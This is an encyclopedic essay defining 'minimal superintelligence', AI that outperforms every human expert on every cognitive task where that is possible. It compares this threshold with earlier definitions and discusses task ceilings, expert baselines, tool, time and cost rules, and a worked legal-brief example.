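# Minimal superintelligence: AI that outperforms every human expert wherever that is possible

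## Where the idea comes from and why a lower threshold is needed

Minimal superintelligence is artificial intelligence that outperforms every human expert, by any margin, at every cognitive task where that is possible. It is the lowest level of ability that could fairly be called "superintelligence". A system at this level would find proofs a little better than the best living mathematician, plan a lawsuit a little better than the best litigator, and have a similar lead in diagnosis, engineering design, negotiation and every other kind of mental work. It would not have to outperform humanity as a whole, or win where nobody can. Tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw when both players play carefully, so a draw would not count against the system.

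A chess engine falls far short of minimal superintelligence, which requires outperforming every human expert wherever that is possible. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but a chess engine cannot draft a contract or read an X-ray. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) rated software superhuman at chess, Scrabble, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and the solitaire game FreeCell, but he also described essentially every AI system then in use as narrow.

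### Some basic terms

A cognitive task is work that a person can do by thinking and communicating. A common working test is whether someone could do it remotely, with a computer and a phone. By this test, deciding whether to remove a patient's appendix is a cognitive task, but removing it is not, because someone has to operate in person.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on how capable the AI must be, and some authors doubt that the idea is sound. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) cites one common definition, an AI that can do everything a human can do, and questions whether humans are general in the first place. It argues that AGI, even in its most coherent form, is a flawed concept for describing the future of AI.

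Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, and the word also refers to the speed of that transition. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which AI improves AI, so each gain speeds up the next.

### Definitions with a margin inside them

The worry that machines might outthink people is older than any definition of superintelligence. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 warning that a machine able to think "might think more intelligently than we do". Turing's comparison doesn't require the machine to be more intelligent by any particular margin. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, added a margin in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the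 intellectual activities of any man however clever".

Good had little interest in machines just above the human level, for reasons of cost. In August 1962 B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to produce human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone able to build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. If he was right, doubling the budget would be enough to go from ordinary intelligence to intelligence far beyond the human level, and there would be little need to name the levels in between.

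Bostrom (1998) called the idea "superintelligence", the name now commonly used. His paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, first written in 1997, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He meant this to cover wisdom and dealing with people as well as creative work in science. Like Good, he set the standard by comparison with individual humans. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, he wrote, they are not intellects. They can do things that no single person can, but in many fields they do worse than one brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

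In *FAQ*, a message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1998) used the phrase "weak superintelligence" for a human-like brain running at higher speed, such as a digital copy of a person that thinks a thousand times faster than the original. Strong superintelligence would be better in kind. No amount of speeding up turns a dog's brain into a human one, and some people suspect that a mind could be superior to ours in the same way. "Weak" refers to the source of the advantage, whatever its size, so the term doesn't set a lower threshold for superintelligence. Bostrom allowed that the distinction between weak and strong might not be clear-cut.

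The best-known definition comes from Bostrom's 2014 book, which describes a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in "virtually all domains of interest". *AI as IA* (2025) quotes the passage at greater length and shows that Bostrom offered this definition "tentatively". Wilks cites another wording from the book, which Bostrom conceded was vague, about intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds". Even the machine Bostrom called "weakly superintelligent" was far ahead of humans. He imagined adding the contents of the Library of Congress to Watson, IBM's *Jeopardy!* program, and wrote that such a system "knows much more than any human being and thinks vastly faster".

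Side by side, the definitions differ in breadth, and only the last does without a large margin:

| Definition | Whom the machine must beat | Where | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | "any man however clever" | "all the intellectual activities" | "far surpass" |
| Bostrom, 1997 | "the best human brains" | "practically every field" | "much smarter" |
| Bostrom, 2014 | "humans" | "virtually all domains of interest" | "greatly exceeds" |
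| Minimal superintelligence | every human expert | any cognitive task where superiority is possible | any margin |

"Far", "much" and "greatly" don't specify how large a margin is required, and restating a definition in formal language doesn't fix this. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) restates Good's 1965 definition for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, under which a machine is superintelligent if and only if, in every intellectual domain, its intelligence far surpasses that of every human. This makes both uses of "every" exact but leaves "far" undefined. If *h(t)* is the best human expert's performance on a task *t*, and *s(t)* is the machine's, Good's definition requires *s(t)* ≫ *h(t)* on every task, and ≫ ("much greater than") has no fixed meaning until someone chooses a number. Minimal superintelligence needs no such number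 because it requires only *s(t)* > *h(t)*, on every task where that is possible.

Bostrom's definition is also loose about breadth. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) illustrates his 2014 definition with a diagram of 20 domains, in which a hypothetical superintelligence exceeds human performance in all but three, so "virtually all" can mean 17 out of 20. Minimal superintelligence requires a smaller margin over humans but is stricter about breadth. A machine far ahead of the best humans in 17 domains but behind them in the other three might satisfy Bostrom's definition without being minimally superintelligent.

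Listing feats does not mark the boundary either. Wilks complains that Bostrom illustrated the abilities of a superintelligence with problems such as peptide folding, which most readers cannot judge. A narrow program has also since taken over that task, which was supposed to show what general superintelligence could do. In 2021, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* listed a protein-folding predictor beside the pocket calculator as "savant" software, meaning a system far above humans in only one or a few domains.

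### What a boundary is for

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Scoring that forecast in 2000 didn't require a precise definition, because no machine came close. Precise definitions start to matter when machines do come close. Suppose that AI overtakes the last human expert on the last remaining task one January, and then improves at a steady pace. Two forecasters could agree on every later test result and still date the arrival of Good's machine years apart, because one counts a ten percent lead as "far" surpassing humans and the other requires a tenfold lead. They could not disagree in that way about when AI first outperformed every expert. It might be very hard in practice to establish that no expert anywhere still held a lead, but that dispute would be about evidence, and more testing could narrow it.

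The missing boundary matters more the longer AI spends near it. If AI went from human level to far better than people in a few weeks, one word could serve for both. Bostrom compared progress to a train that "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station". The experts whose survey answers he reported expected slower progress. They gave superintelligence a 10 percent chance of following within two years of human-level machine intelligence, and a 75 percent chance within thirty. Human-level here means that a machine does most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Bostrom warned that the samples were small, and he put more weight on a quick transition than the respondents did. Still, answers like theirs allow for decades in which machines are better than people without being "greatly" better, and the older definitions provide no word for that period.

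Some arguments also seem to require less capability than the older definitions do. For example, Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on the machine being better than humans at designing machines, and at first sight, being slightly better would be enough.

### One word for many levels

The older definitions might still serve for rough purposes if people kept to them, but usage has spread in both directions. *AI as IA* follows Bostrom in speaking of "domain-specific" superintelligence, and gives as examples Deep Blue and AlphaZero, Google's program for Go, chess and shogi. On that usage, the chess engine is superintelligent, though only at chess. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* rejects the usage as a corruption of the definition and prefers "savant". According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosopher Susan Schneider also distinguishes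 savant AI from superintelligence.

For general systems, definitions disagree about how capable a system must be to count as superintelligent. Alan D. Thompson's *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)* sets AGI at the level of the median human and artificial superintelligence, or ASI, at the level of an expert human in practically any field. A machine that equaled experts without beating any of them would therefore qualify as ASI. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets a much higher bar. It defines "full" AGI as a system that performs at or above top expert level on essentially all cognitive tasks and can learn new skills and apply them in new domains, and it places superintelligence somewhere beyond that.

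A single machine could match the best expert in every field and learn new fields readily, yet surpass the experts in none. It would be superintelligent by Thompson's definition. Keep the Future Human would call it AGI, and it would fall well short of superintelligence by any of Bostrom's definitions. These classifications differ only in how they define the terms, since the machine's abilities are the same in each case.

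Other writers reserve the word "superintelligence" for something higher still. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of AI, applies it only to AI that vastly outstrips human intelligence. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, uses "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI so far beyond humanity as a whole that humanity could not resist it. People also use the word loosely, for anything from models with brilliant but patchy coding skill to something like a god. A prediction that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 therefore means very little until the speaker specifies a level.

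### The name

"Minimal superintelligence" is not a fixed term, and no author has an established claim to it. People who write about this level of AI mostly use their own terms. *If Anyone Builds It* uses "superhuman AI" for a system that is clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems and working out what is true, though its lead may be mild and top humans may still do better at a few tasks. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses "top-human-expert-dominating AI". Steve Newman's essay *Intermediate Superintelligence* is named after the level he treats as the deadline for learning to manage systems smarter than people. These terms are close in meaning to minimal superintelligence but not synonymous with it. For instance, the exceptions that *If Anyone Builds It* allows would keep a system below the threshold for minimal superintelligence.

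The breadth of the requirement answers much of the objection to the word "super" in the name. The word suggests a different class of being, and a machine slightly better than the best lawyer may not seem to qualify. But the same machine must also be better than the best chemist, the best programmer and the best diplomat, and no person leads in more than a few fields. Keep the Future Human points out that no individual human can even match top experts across all fields, and that only large groups of experts who pool their knowledge can.

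The demand for a lead on every task is harder to defend, at least as a measure of intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues for a "nonlinear" model, on which an AI system can make strange errors and still have outstanding general intelligence, or score high on an IQ test without having broad abilities. If that is right, a system could miss the threshold because of one task and still be more intelligent, on any sensible overall judgment, than every person alive. The threshold can still be used to date when a system first leads on every task, but it is a poor guide to how capable systems are in the years before then.

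## Which tasks count, and what "where superiority is possible" means

On each cognitive task *t*, the threshold compares the system's score, *S(t)*, with the human best, *H(t)*. Making "where possible" exact takes a third number, the ceiling, *C(t)*: the best score that any possible system could reach with the same information and resources. The system is minimally superintelligent if

*S(t)* > *H(t)* on every task where *C(t)* > *H(t)*.

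Each score is an average over many attempts, because a beginner at poker will sometimes beat a champion in one hand by luck. Each task is a class of problems, such as games of chess or tax returns, and never a single question with a fixed answer. On a single question, the highest possible score would always be perfect, because a program that only printed the right answer would achieve it.

The best possible performance on a task matters only for deciding whether the task counts. Nobody knows how well a perfect chess player would do against today's engines, but the engines beat every human, so superiority is possible and chess counts. The system then has to play better than every human expert, however much better perfect play would be.

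### Tasks that people already do perfectly

Since careful players always draw at tic-tac-toe, the human best there equals the ceiling, and the game drops out of the comparison.

A definition without the clause "where superiority is possible" can make superintelligence impossible by accident. Under *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), a superintelligent machine must lead groups of human experts in every family of tasks, and its average lead divided by the standard error of that lead must reach a chosen threshold, such as 2. If one family consists of games like tic-tac-toe, which both the experts and the machine play perfectly, the lead and its standard error are both zero. The ratio is then undefined, so the machine cannot pass, however good it is at other tasks. The formula is more useful for tasks where experts can be outperformed. The standard error shrinks as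 a family grows, so a small but steady lead passes once there are enough tasks. The formula therefore tests whether a lead is real rather than how large it is, which is roughly what "by any margin" requires in practice.

Dropping the perfect tasks leaves a gap, though. Read literally, the definition would allow a system to lose every game of tic-tac-toe and get every phone number wrong, because those tasks no longer count. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent* (2016), an entry from the online reference work Arbital that LessWrong now hosts, closes the gap. It requires a superintelligence to be at least "optimal" in any domain where it is not far above humans. Adapted to the minimal threshold, the rule has two parts:

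- where *C(t)* > *H(t)*, the system must score above *H(t)*;
- everywhere else, it must score *C(t)*.

Human experts are possible systems, so the best possible performance on a task should never be below that of the best expert. The corrected definition therefore describes a system that is never worse than the best expert and is better wherever that is possible.

The rules of a task also need to be specified. Yudkowsky notes that a superintelligence that strongly wanted to win a real-world game of tic-tac-toe might sabotage its opponent. That is a different task from the pencil-and-paper game, because it allows many more moves and leaves plenty of room to outperform the best human.

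### Five grades of performance

Yudkowsky sorts a machine's performance within a domain into five grades:

- subhuman: worse than most humans;
- par-human: about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others;
- weakly superhuman: ahead of every human most of the time, and ahead of most humans always;
- strongly superhuman: ahead of every human by a significant margin;
- optimal: impossible to improve on.

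An AI that only narrowly beats every expert usually counts as weakly superhuman. A chess program slightly stronger than the world champion would lose some games to the champion but win a long enough match, and it would beat most other players almost every time. Some narrow leads don't fit any grade well. A program that finishes every sum a tenth of a second before the fastest human always beats everyone, which is more than the weak grade describes, but its lead may be too small for the strong grade. Yudkowsky reserves "superintelligence" for systems that are strongly superhuman or optimal in every domain, so a system that only just passed the minimal threshold normally wouldn't meet his definition.

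A companion entry, *Relative ability*, adds a grade called "efficient", at which human advice no longer improves the machine's play. According to the entry, computers played chess about as well as exceptionally competent humans just before 1996, always won by 2006, and became efficient only around 2016. So for about ten years, a machine could beat any human and still benefit from human advice. The entry also says that even a strongly superhuman player might have odd weak spots and make moves that a master can see are wrong.

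Whether such blunders matter depends on how finely the tasks are divided. A machine that wins at chess overall but is weak in blocked positions passes if "chess" is one task, but fails if "choosing a move in a blocked position" is a task of its own. If the tasks are divided finely enough, minimal superintelligence becomes close to efficiency in every domain, which is a much stricter standard. The definition needs tasks of a natural working size, such as a game, a diagnosis or a legal brief, but there is no formula for choosing that size.

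### Possible in logic, in physics or in practice

The ceiling is the best that any "possible" system could do, and "possible" has at least three readings.

On the logical reading, a performance is possible if it involves no contradiction, whatever time, memory and energy it would take. Even then, a perfect score is not always possible. No program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the limits on any superintelligence. A machine could still settle more cases than any person, so the task would count as one where superiority is possible.

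The logical reading fails on tasks that are logically possible but physically impossible. For example, a hash function turns any message into a short scrambled code, and a task might require finding a matching message for nine codes out of ten. A machine with unlimited time could pass by trying every message. But if the function has no hidden weakness and the codes are long enough, no human could pass, and neither could any machine that fits in the universe. Superiority on this task is still logically possible, so the definition would require it, and no system could ever qualify.

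The physical reading avoids this by setting the ceiling at the best performance the laws of nature allow. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, list several physical limits, including the speed of light, Bremermann's limit on how fast anything can compute, and the Bekenstein bound on how much information fits into a finite space with finite energy. Measurements are never exact, and experiments on weather or living bodies take real time unless someone can simulate them precisely. But the physical ceiling is unknown for most tasks, and Genewein and colleagues concede that these limits don't easily show whether a particular feat, such as "curing" ageing, is possible.

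Applying the definition requires knowing only whether the ceiling on a task is above the best human performance. Any machine that beats the experts proves that it is. If a system draws level with the best experts and stays there, either both have reached the ceiling or the system is not good enough yet. *Relative ability* makes a similar point, that only knowledge of the absolute limit can rule out strongly superhuman performance. It is therefore easier to show that a system has passed on a given task than to show that it should be excused because superiority is impossible.

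There is good reason to expect that AI could outperform human experts on most tasks. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) argues that brains evolved under limits on energy use and head size that wouldn't apply to a machine. It cites estimates that neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, while a modern chip runs at about two billion cycles a second, and that signals travel about a million times faster in optical cable than in nerves. Faster thinking is therefore physically possible, but it may not improve the result on every task.

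A more practical reading would count only systems that engineers could build soon. This has some appeal because something can be physically possible even if nobody will ever be able to make it. AI Impacts gives the example of a waterfall whose water is arranged exactly as Niagara's was over the past ten minutes. That arrangement is possible, since it has just happened, but people may never be able to produce it on purpose. AI Impacts doubts that building superhuman AI is difficult in the same way.

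The practical reading is flawed because it makes the threshold depend on how good engineers are. In 1997, nobody could have built a machine within a few years that drafted contracts as well as a good lawyer. The ceiling for contracts would then have been below the human best, and a system would have needed only to match the best existing contract-drafting software. A system combining Deep Blue, a pocket calculator and the leading program for every other task might have counted as superintelligent in 1997, and the same system would have stopped qualifying as software improved.

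Taking this reading one step further makes the definition empty. If "possible" means possible for the system under test, then *C(t)* equals *S(t)*, and the system only has to beat every human on the tasks where it already does, and match its own score on the rest. Any system meets that standard, even one that can do nothing. Of the three readings, only the physical one gives a fixed threshold that a system might cross.

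### Some hard examples

The table applies the repaired definition, on the physical reading, to tasks with very different ceilings.

| Task | Human best compared with the ceiling | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two 20-digit numbers | Equal if only correctness counts and there is no hurry; far below it against the clock | Always be right; against the clock, also be faster |
| Chess | Below it, as engines have shown | Outscore the world champion |
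| Calling a fair coin | Equal, at half the calls right | Nothing special: any guess reaches the ceiling |
| Choosing lunch from a menu | Very close to it | Choose as well as a person, and slightly better if there is room |
| Proving theorems | Below it | Do better than the best mathematician |
| Persuading one particular person | Unknown | Do better than the best persuader who knows as much about that person, if anything could |
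| Poetry | Undefined until someone picks the judges | Please a fixed panel more than the best poet does |

The lunch example comes from AI Impacts, which groups it with making a booking and recording a phone number as tasks where people already get most of the available value. A machine could still do all three faster or more cheaply. If the score includes time, hardly any task is exempt. Even tic-tac-toe counts again, because a computer can play a perfect game much faster than a person can. *Relative ability* makes the same point about arithmetic, where a machine could be billions of times better on speed. The number of exempt tasks therefore depends heavily on what the score includes, and a fair comparison needs separate rules for speed and cost.

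Perfect performance in mathematics is impossible, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. But the best mathematicians are nowhere near that limit. Genewein and colleagues list AI results from 2026, including a proof, which no human had managed, that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time.

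Forecasting is more contested, because some of the error comes from the unpredictability of events. *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, calls this "irreducible error" and argues that in many fields people are already close to the limit it sets. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, says both predictions are already false or soon will be.

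Past performance is a poor guide to the limit of what is possible. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) accepts that prediction has limits but argues that humans need not be near them. Its main evidence is the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest whose organizers scored predictions on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. The best participants, the "superforecasters", scored 0.25 at the end of the first year, against 0.37 for the others, and 0.07 by the end of the second. Although they had no special expertise in most of the questions, they also beat professional intelligence analysts who could read classified data, which showed that the analysts' performance was not the limit.

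In long-range political forecasting, by contrast, AI may have almost no room to improve on experts. Sotala quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that such forecasting is impossible after an earlier study found that experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein asked how anyone could have foreseen the twentieth century if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. If they are right, even the best possible forecasts would be little better than guesses.

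Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about elections, election forecasting could still belong in the test. They predict no *meaningful* advantage for AI, but the definition requires any advantage that is possible, however small. If people are near the ceiling but not at it, the system still has to beat them. Such a small lead would be hard to detect. Suppose a machine and the best human forecaster answer the same yes-or-no questions, disagree on one in ten, and the machine is right half a percentage point more often. It would take about 16,000 questions for that lead to reach two standard errors.

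A fair comparison of persuasive skill requires the AI and the human expert to have the same information. The person best able to change a woman's mind may be her sister, who has known her for forty years. A machine that had never heard of her would probably do worse, but that would tell us little about its skill at persuasion. Even with equal information, we can't tell how persuasive anyone could be, because when a person rejects every argument they hear, nobody knows whether a different one would have worked.

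The difficulty with poetry is how to score it. Given a particular panel of judges, the human best is the highest average rating any poet can earn from them. A higher rating is probably possible, since no poet writes for one panel's taste every time. The judges must not know who wrote each poem, or they could mark one down just because a machine wrote it. A different panel might choose a different winner, so anyone claiming that an AI beats every poet has to specify whose taste they mean.

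### Is there such a thing as "every task"?

The most persistent objection to thresholds of this kind is that nobody can list all the tasks. Yann LeCun, then outgoing chief AI scientist at Meta, argued on a podcast that people seem general to themselves only because they can't think of the problems they can't solve. "There's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine," he said, as quoted in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025). Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, develop the argument by writing that evolution fitted humans to the tasks that kept them alive, and that it is circular to call that range general and then use humans as the model of generality. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since a program on an ordinary computer can play far better.

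Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he granted that any finite system must specialize to some degree. But he argued that a brain, like a general-purpose computer, can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that humans had invented chess. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

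Goldfeder and colleagues seem right on that narrower point, but it does little to undermine minimal superintelligence. The definition compares a system with human experts and doesn't assume that those experts are general. If humans are bad at chess, *H(t)* is low for chess and easier for the system to exceed. Goldfeder and colleagues also warn that a system that folds both proteins and laundry will probably do worse at each than specialized machines, but the threshold compares the system only with people. A system may also contain specialists of its own and pass each problem to the right one, an arrangement that they discuss.

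The list of tasks is the harder part, and here a mathematical result supports the objectors. If "every task" meant every computable one, no machine could ever be minimally superintelligent. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) considers all computable environments, meaning worlds whose rules a computer could simulate, and proves that no agent is at least as good as another in all of them and better in some. Suppose an expert and a machine first act differently at some moment. There is a world that treats them identically up to that moment, and afterwards gives full reward forever to anyone who acted as the expert did and nothing to anyone else. The machine loses there, however clever it is. The words "where possible" excuse that loss, because nothing can beat full reward. But if the world instead gives the expert half the reward and reserves full reward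 for some third action, superiority is possible and the machine still gets nothing.

Averaging over the tasks still requires a choice about how to weight them. The Legg–Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use as an informal grounding for their own levels, averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives more weight to simpler ones. How simple a task is depends on the language used to describe it. Leike and Hutter showed that for any strategy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, some choice of language gives it nearly the highest score available.

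So the tasks have to come from some narrower class, and someone has to choose it. Genewein and colleagues suggest restricting them to tasks of "current and future human interest". The remote-work test is another restriction, and it excludes Leike and Hutter's worlds because nobody hires a worker to guess which arbitrary action is rewarded. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer to measure how fast a system learns rather than how well it performs. They propose a goal called superhuman adaptable intelligence, which is the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to learn useful tasks that humans can't. That definition still relies on "any task humans can do", and they leave "useful" for others to define.

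The choice of tasks also has political consequences. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that whoever sets the working definition of AGI also determines when someone can announce that it has been reached, which can move company valuations and trigger or delay regulation. The same applies to minimal superintelligence. A company that picks its own tasks can leave out the ones its system fails, and a skeptic can keep adding new ones. A partial remedy is to publish a rule for admitting tasks before the test, then let anyone nominate tasks that fit it. Losing on one such task would disprove the claim that a system beats every expert at everything, which no finite number of wins could prove.

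### A proof that superhuman AI cannot exist

*Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) raises a different kind of objection, a proof that superhuman AI conflicts with three assumptions. He calls a machine superhuman if it outperforms a representative human in at least one game, that human never outperforms it in any game, and experts never judge its play below average. The three assumptions are that the human can read the machine's source code and so knows its strategy, always makes the most profitable reply, and has a mind that the machine cannot copy or predict.

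The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing to continue or stop. Each time a player continues, the total prize and the other player's payoff grow. The player with the last turn earns more by stopping, so the player before does better to stop first, and so on back to the first turn. By this reasoning, the first player should stop immediately. In experiments on long versions of the game, most people continue at their first chance and earn much more as a result.

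If the machine always or nearly always stops at once, it earns less than ordinary people, and experts will judge its play below average. If it continues often enough to avoid that, the human knows when it plans to stop and can stop just before, earning more than the machine whichever of them moves first. Either way the machine fails a condition, so no machine can be superhuman.

Ismail shows that the result fails if any one of the three assumptions is dropped. The assumption about source code is especially hard to accept as a condition of a fair contest, since a chess match would not be fair if only one player could read the other's plans. Ismail's notion of outperformance also fits this game poorly, because both players can do well together. A machine that collects a large sum while its opponent collects slightly more has done better for itself than one that stops at once and takes very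 little.

The minimal definition also compares the machine with the best human expert in its position, rather than with its opponent. *H(t)* is the score that expert would get with the same information and the same exposure. A human whose plans were all visible to a rational opponent, and who couldn't read that opponent's mind, would face the same dilemma, so the proof doesn't show that the machine would do worse than that human.

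## Which humans must be beaten, and on what terms

The human best on a task, *H(t)*, belongs to a different person on almost every task. If *hᵢ(t)* is the score of person *i*, then

*H(t)* = the highest *hᵢ(t)* of any person *i*.

No individual meets this standard. As Yampolskiy argued in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), people cannot easily transfer their skills to each other to form a "union function" of everything humans can do, though an AI could, at least in theory, combine those skills.

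"Outperforms every human expert" also has a weaker reading, on which the system only has to beat each person overall. Yampolskiy argued that the AI programs of 2020, combined into one agent, would on average outperform any person across all possible problem domains. Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) similarly predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would beat "any human" at writing down plans. He meant that AI would write better plans than any one person could, averaged over all the businesses that have hired the consultancy McKinsey, not that it would beat the best human in each domain.

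The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a lawyer scores 90 in law and 20 in chemistry, a chemist scores the reverse, and a machine scores 80 in both. The machine beats each of them overall, averaging 80 to their 55. But the lawyer is still the better choice for a lawsuit. Minimal superintelligence uses the stricter, task-by-task standard, which the machine fails in both law and chemistry.

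### Finding the best expert

Nobody can test every expert, so real comparisons use a small sample. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, uses 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They were paid to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two people attempt each task, and the best attempt becomes the human baseline.

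That is the right kind of baseline, but two people is a very small sample. If experts' scores follow a bell curve, the better of two is on average about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a thousand is about 3.2. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) sets a lower bar for six AI research tasks, the mean score of experts who worked on them for about eight hours.

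Experts also have to try, because the score of a bored expert paid a flat fee is weak evidence of *H(t)*. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, warns that testers can underestimate people, just as they can underestimate models. It requires reports to state how much time participants had and what resources they could use. To get full credit, reports must also describe how participants were motivated and how long they typically spent on a question.

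### Teams and copies

In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Ryan Greenblatt set out terms for top-human-expert-dominating AI (TEDAI), a close relative of minimal superintelligence. The table compares them with the terms Ngo uses and those Google DeepMind's researchers use for a much higher level.

| | Human side | Copies of the AI | Time | Cost | Humans' tools |
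|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Top experts | Limited only by the cost rule | AI at least twice as fast | AI at most five times as expensive | No AI newer than January 2023 |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Possibly millions | Ten years for the humans; about a tenth of that or less for the AI | No limit stated | Technology of 2010 |
| Ngo | Any group of *n* people | Left open | A fixed time *t* for the humans; any amount for the AI | Left open | Not stated |

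In Ngo's notation, a (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* people who work together on a task for time *t*. Minimal superintelligence sets *n* at 1. On a task too big for one person, such as designing an airliner, *H(t)* is therefore only what the best engineer could manage alone in the time allowed, so a system could exceed *H(t)* and still design far worse airliners than Boeing does.

Comparing AI with individual experts requires a rule about outside help, because experts rarely work alone. A doctor who may phone any colleague is effectively a group, and Genewein and colleagues set their bar at large groups partly to avoid deciding how much help an individual may get. A workable rule is that the expert may read anything other people have published but may not get live help from them. The AI needs the same restriction. Otherwise, it could pay the best litigator to write a brief and submit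 it as its own.

Allowing only one copy of the AI against one human would do little to limit the resources used, because one copy working for ten hours may use as much computing as ten copies working for one hour each. A limit on the total budget is easier to apply. Ngo suggests asking what fraction of the world's computing power the AI needs, though he expects that an AI able to do a task at all will almost always need only a negligible fraction. A commenter on Greenblatt's post worried about an AI that succeeds only with an "obscene" amount of computing. Another replied that the gap between what an AI can do at a reasonable cost and at an absurd one may stay small, because the next improvement tends to make the absurdly expensive results affordable.

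### Tools

If the expert may use any tool, including the system under test, she can copy its answer. *H(t)* is then never lower than *S(t)*, so no system can pass. Genewein and colleagues describe a more extreme version, in which humans reach superintelligent performance on any task by first building a superintelligence and then asking it. They also point out that the human threshold keeps rising as better technology and education increase what people can do.

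Banning all tools would be just as bad. Testing a mathematician without paper or an accountant without a spreadsheet would not show how well people can do the work.

Greenblatt chooses a cut-off date instead, as do Genewein and colleagues, but they freeze different things. Genewein and colleagues' DeepMind rule freezes all technology and "cultural artifacts" at 2010, so its hypothetical biologists would have to work without CRISPR gene editing, which dates from 2012. A machine trained on everything published since then would owe some of its lead to newer knowledge. This matters less at the level Genewein and colleagues have in mind, where the human side has tens of thousands of people and ten years, but it would seriously handicap a single expert.

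Greenblatt's rule removes only the newer AI. His reasons are that an expert who mostly defers to an AI turns the test into a comparison of the AI with itself, and that future people may be heavily augmented by AI. His rule is also easier to apply, since a tester can take away a chemist's chatbot but not what she has learned in fifteen years of chemistry. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) go slightly further and allow the humans no AI at all. They define a superhuman AI researcher by whether a company would rather rely solely on automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

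Testers can also allow AI for one part of a job and forbid it for another. In *TasteVal*, the human experts have an AI model to write their code, but they may not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. That makes sense for a test of research judgment, where coding speed should not affect the score. The eight-hour research tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had no such rule, and the paper warns that access to AI tools may have raised the human scores.

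### A worked example

Suppose the task is to write a legal brief, which a panel grades out of 100 without knowing who wrote it. The best human expert takes 40 hours, charges $20,000 and scores 80. An AI system costs $200 per copy per hour and can work in three ways:

- one copy writes a single draft in 10 hours, for $2,000, and scores 76;
- one copy revises its draft over 50 hours, for $10,000, and scores 82;
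- twenty copies work for 15 hours and merge their best ideas, for $60,000, and score 83.

Suppose also that the system can't score above 78 when limited to both 40 hours and $20,000, and that it takes at least 10 hours to finish a draft. Whether it beats the expert then depends on the rules of the comparison.

| Rule | Time allowed | Cost allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | Any | Any | Passes |
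| Equal time | 40 hours | Any | Passes with twenty copies |
| Equal cost | Any | $20,000 | Passes with one copy revising |
| Equal time and equal cost | 40 hours | $20,000 | Fails |
| Greenblatt's limits | 20 hours | $100,000 | Passes with twenty copies |
| Ten times as fast | 4 hours | Any | Fails |

The system passes under Greenblatt's limits but fails on equal terms, even though he requires twice the speed. His limits also let the system spend more, so it can run the extra copies needed to reach that speed. Neither set of limits is stricter in general.

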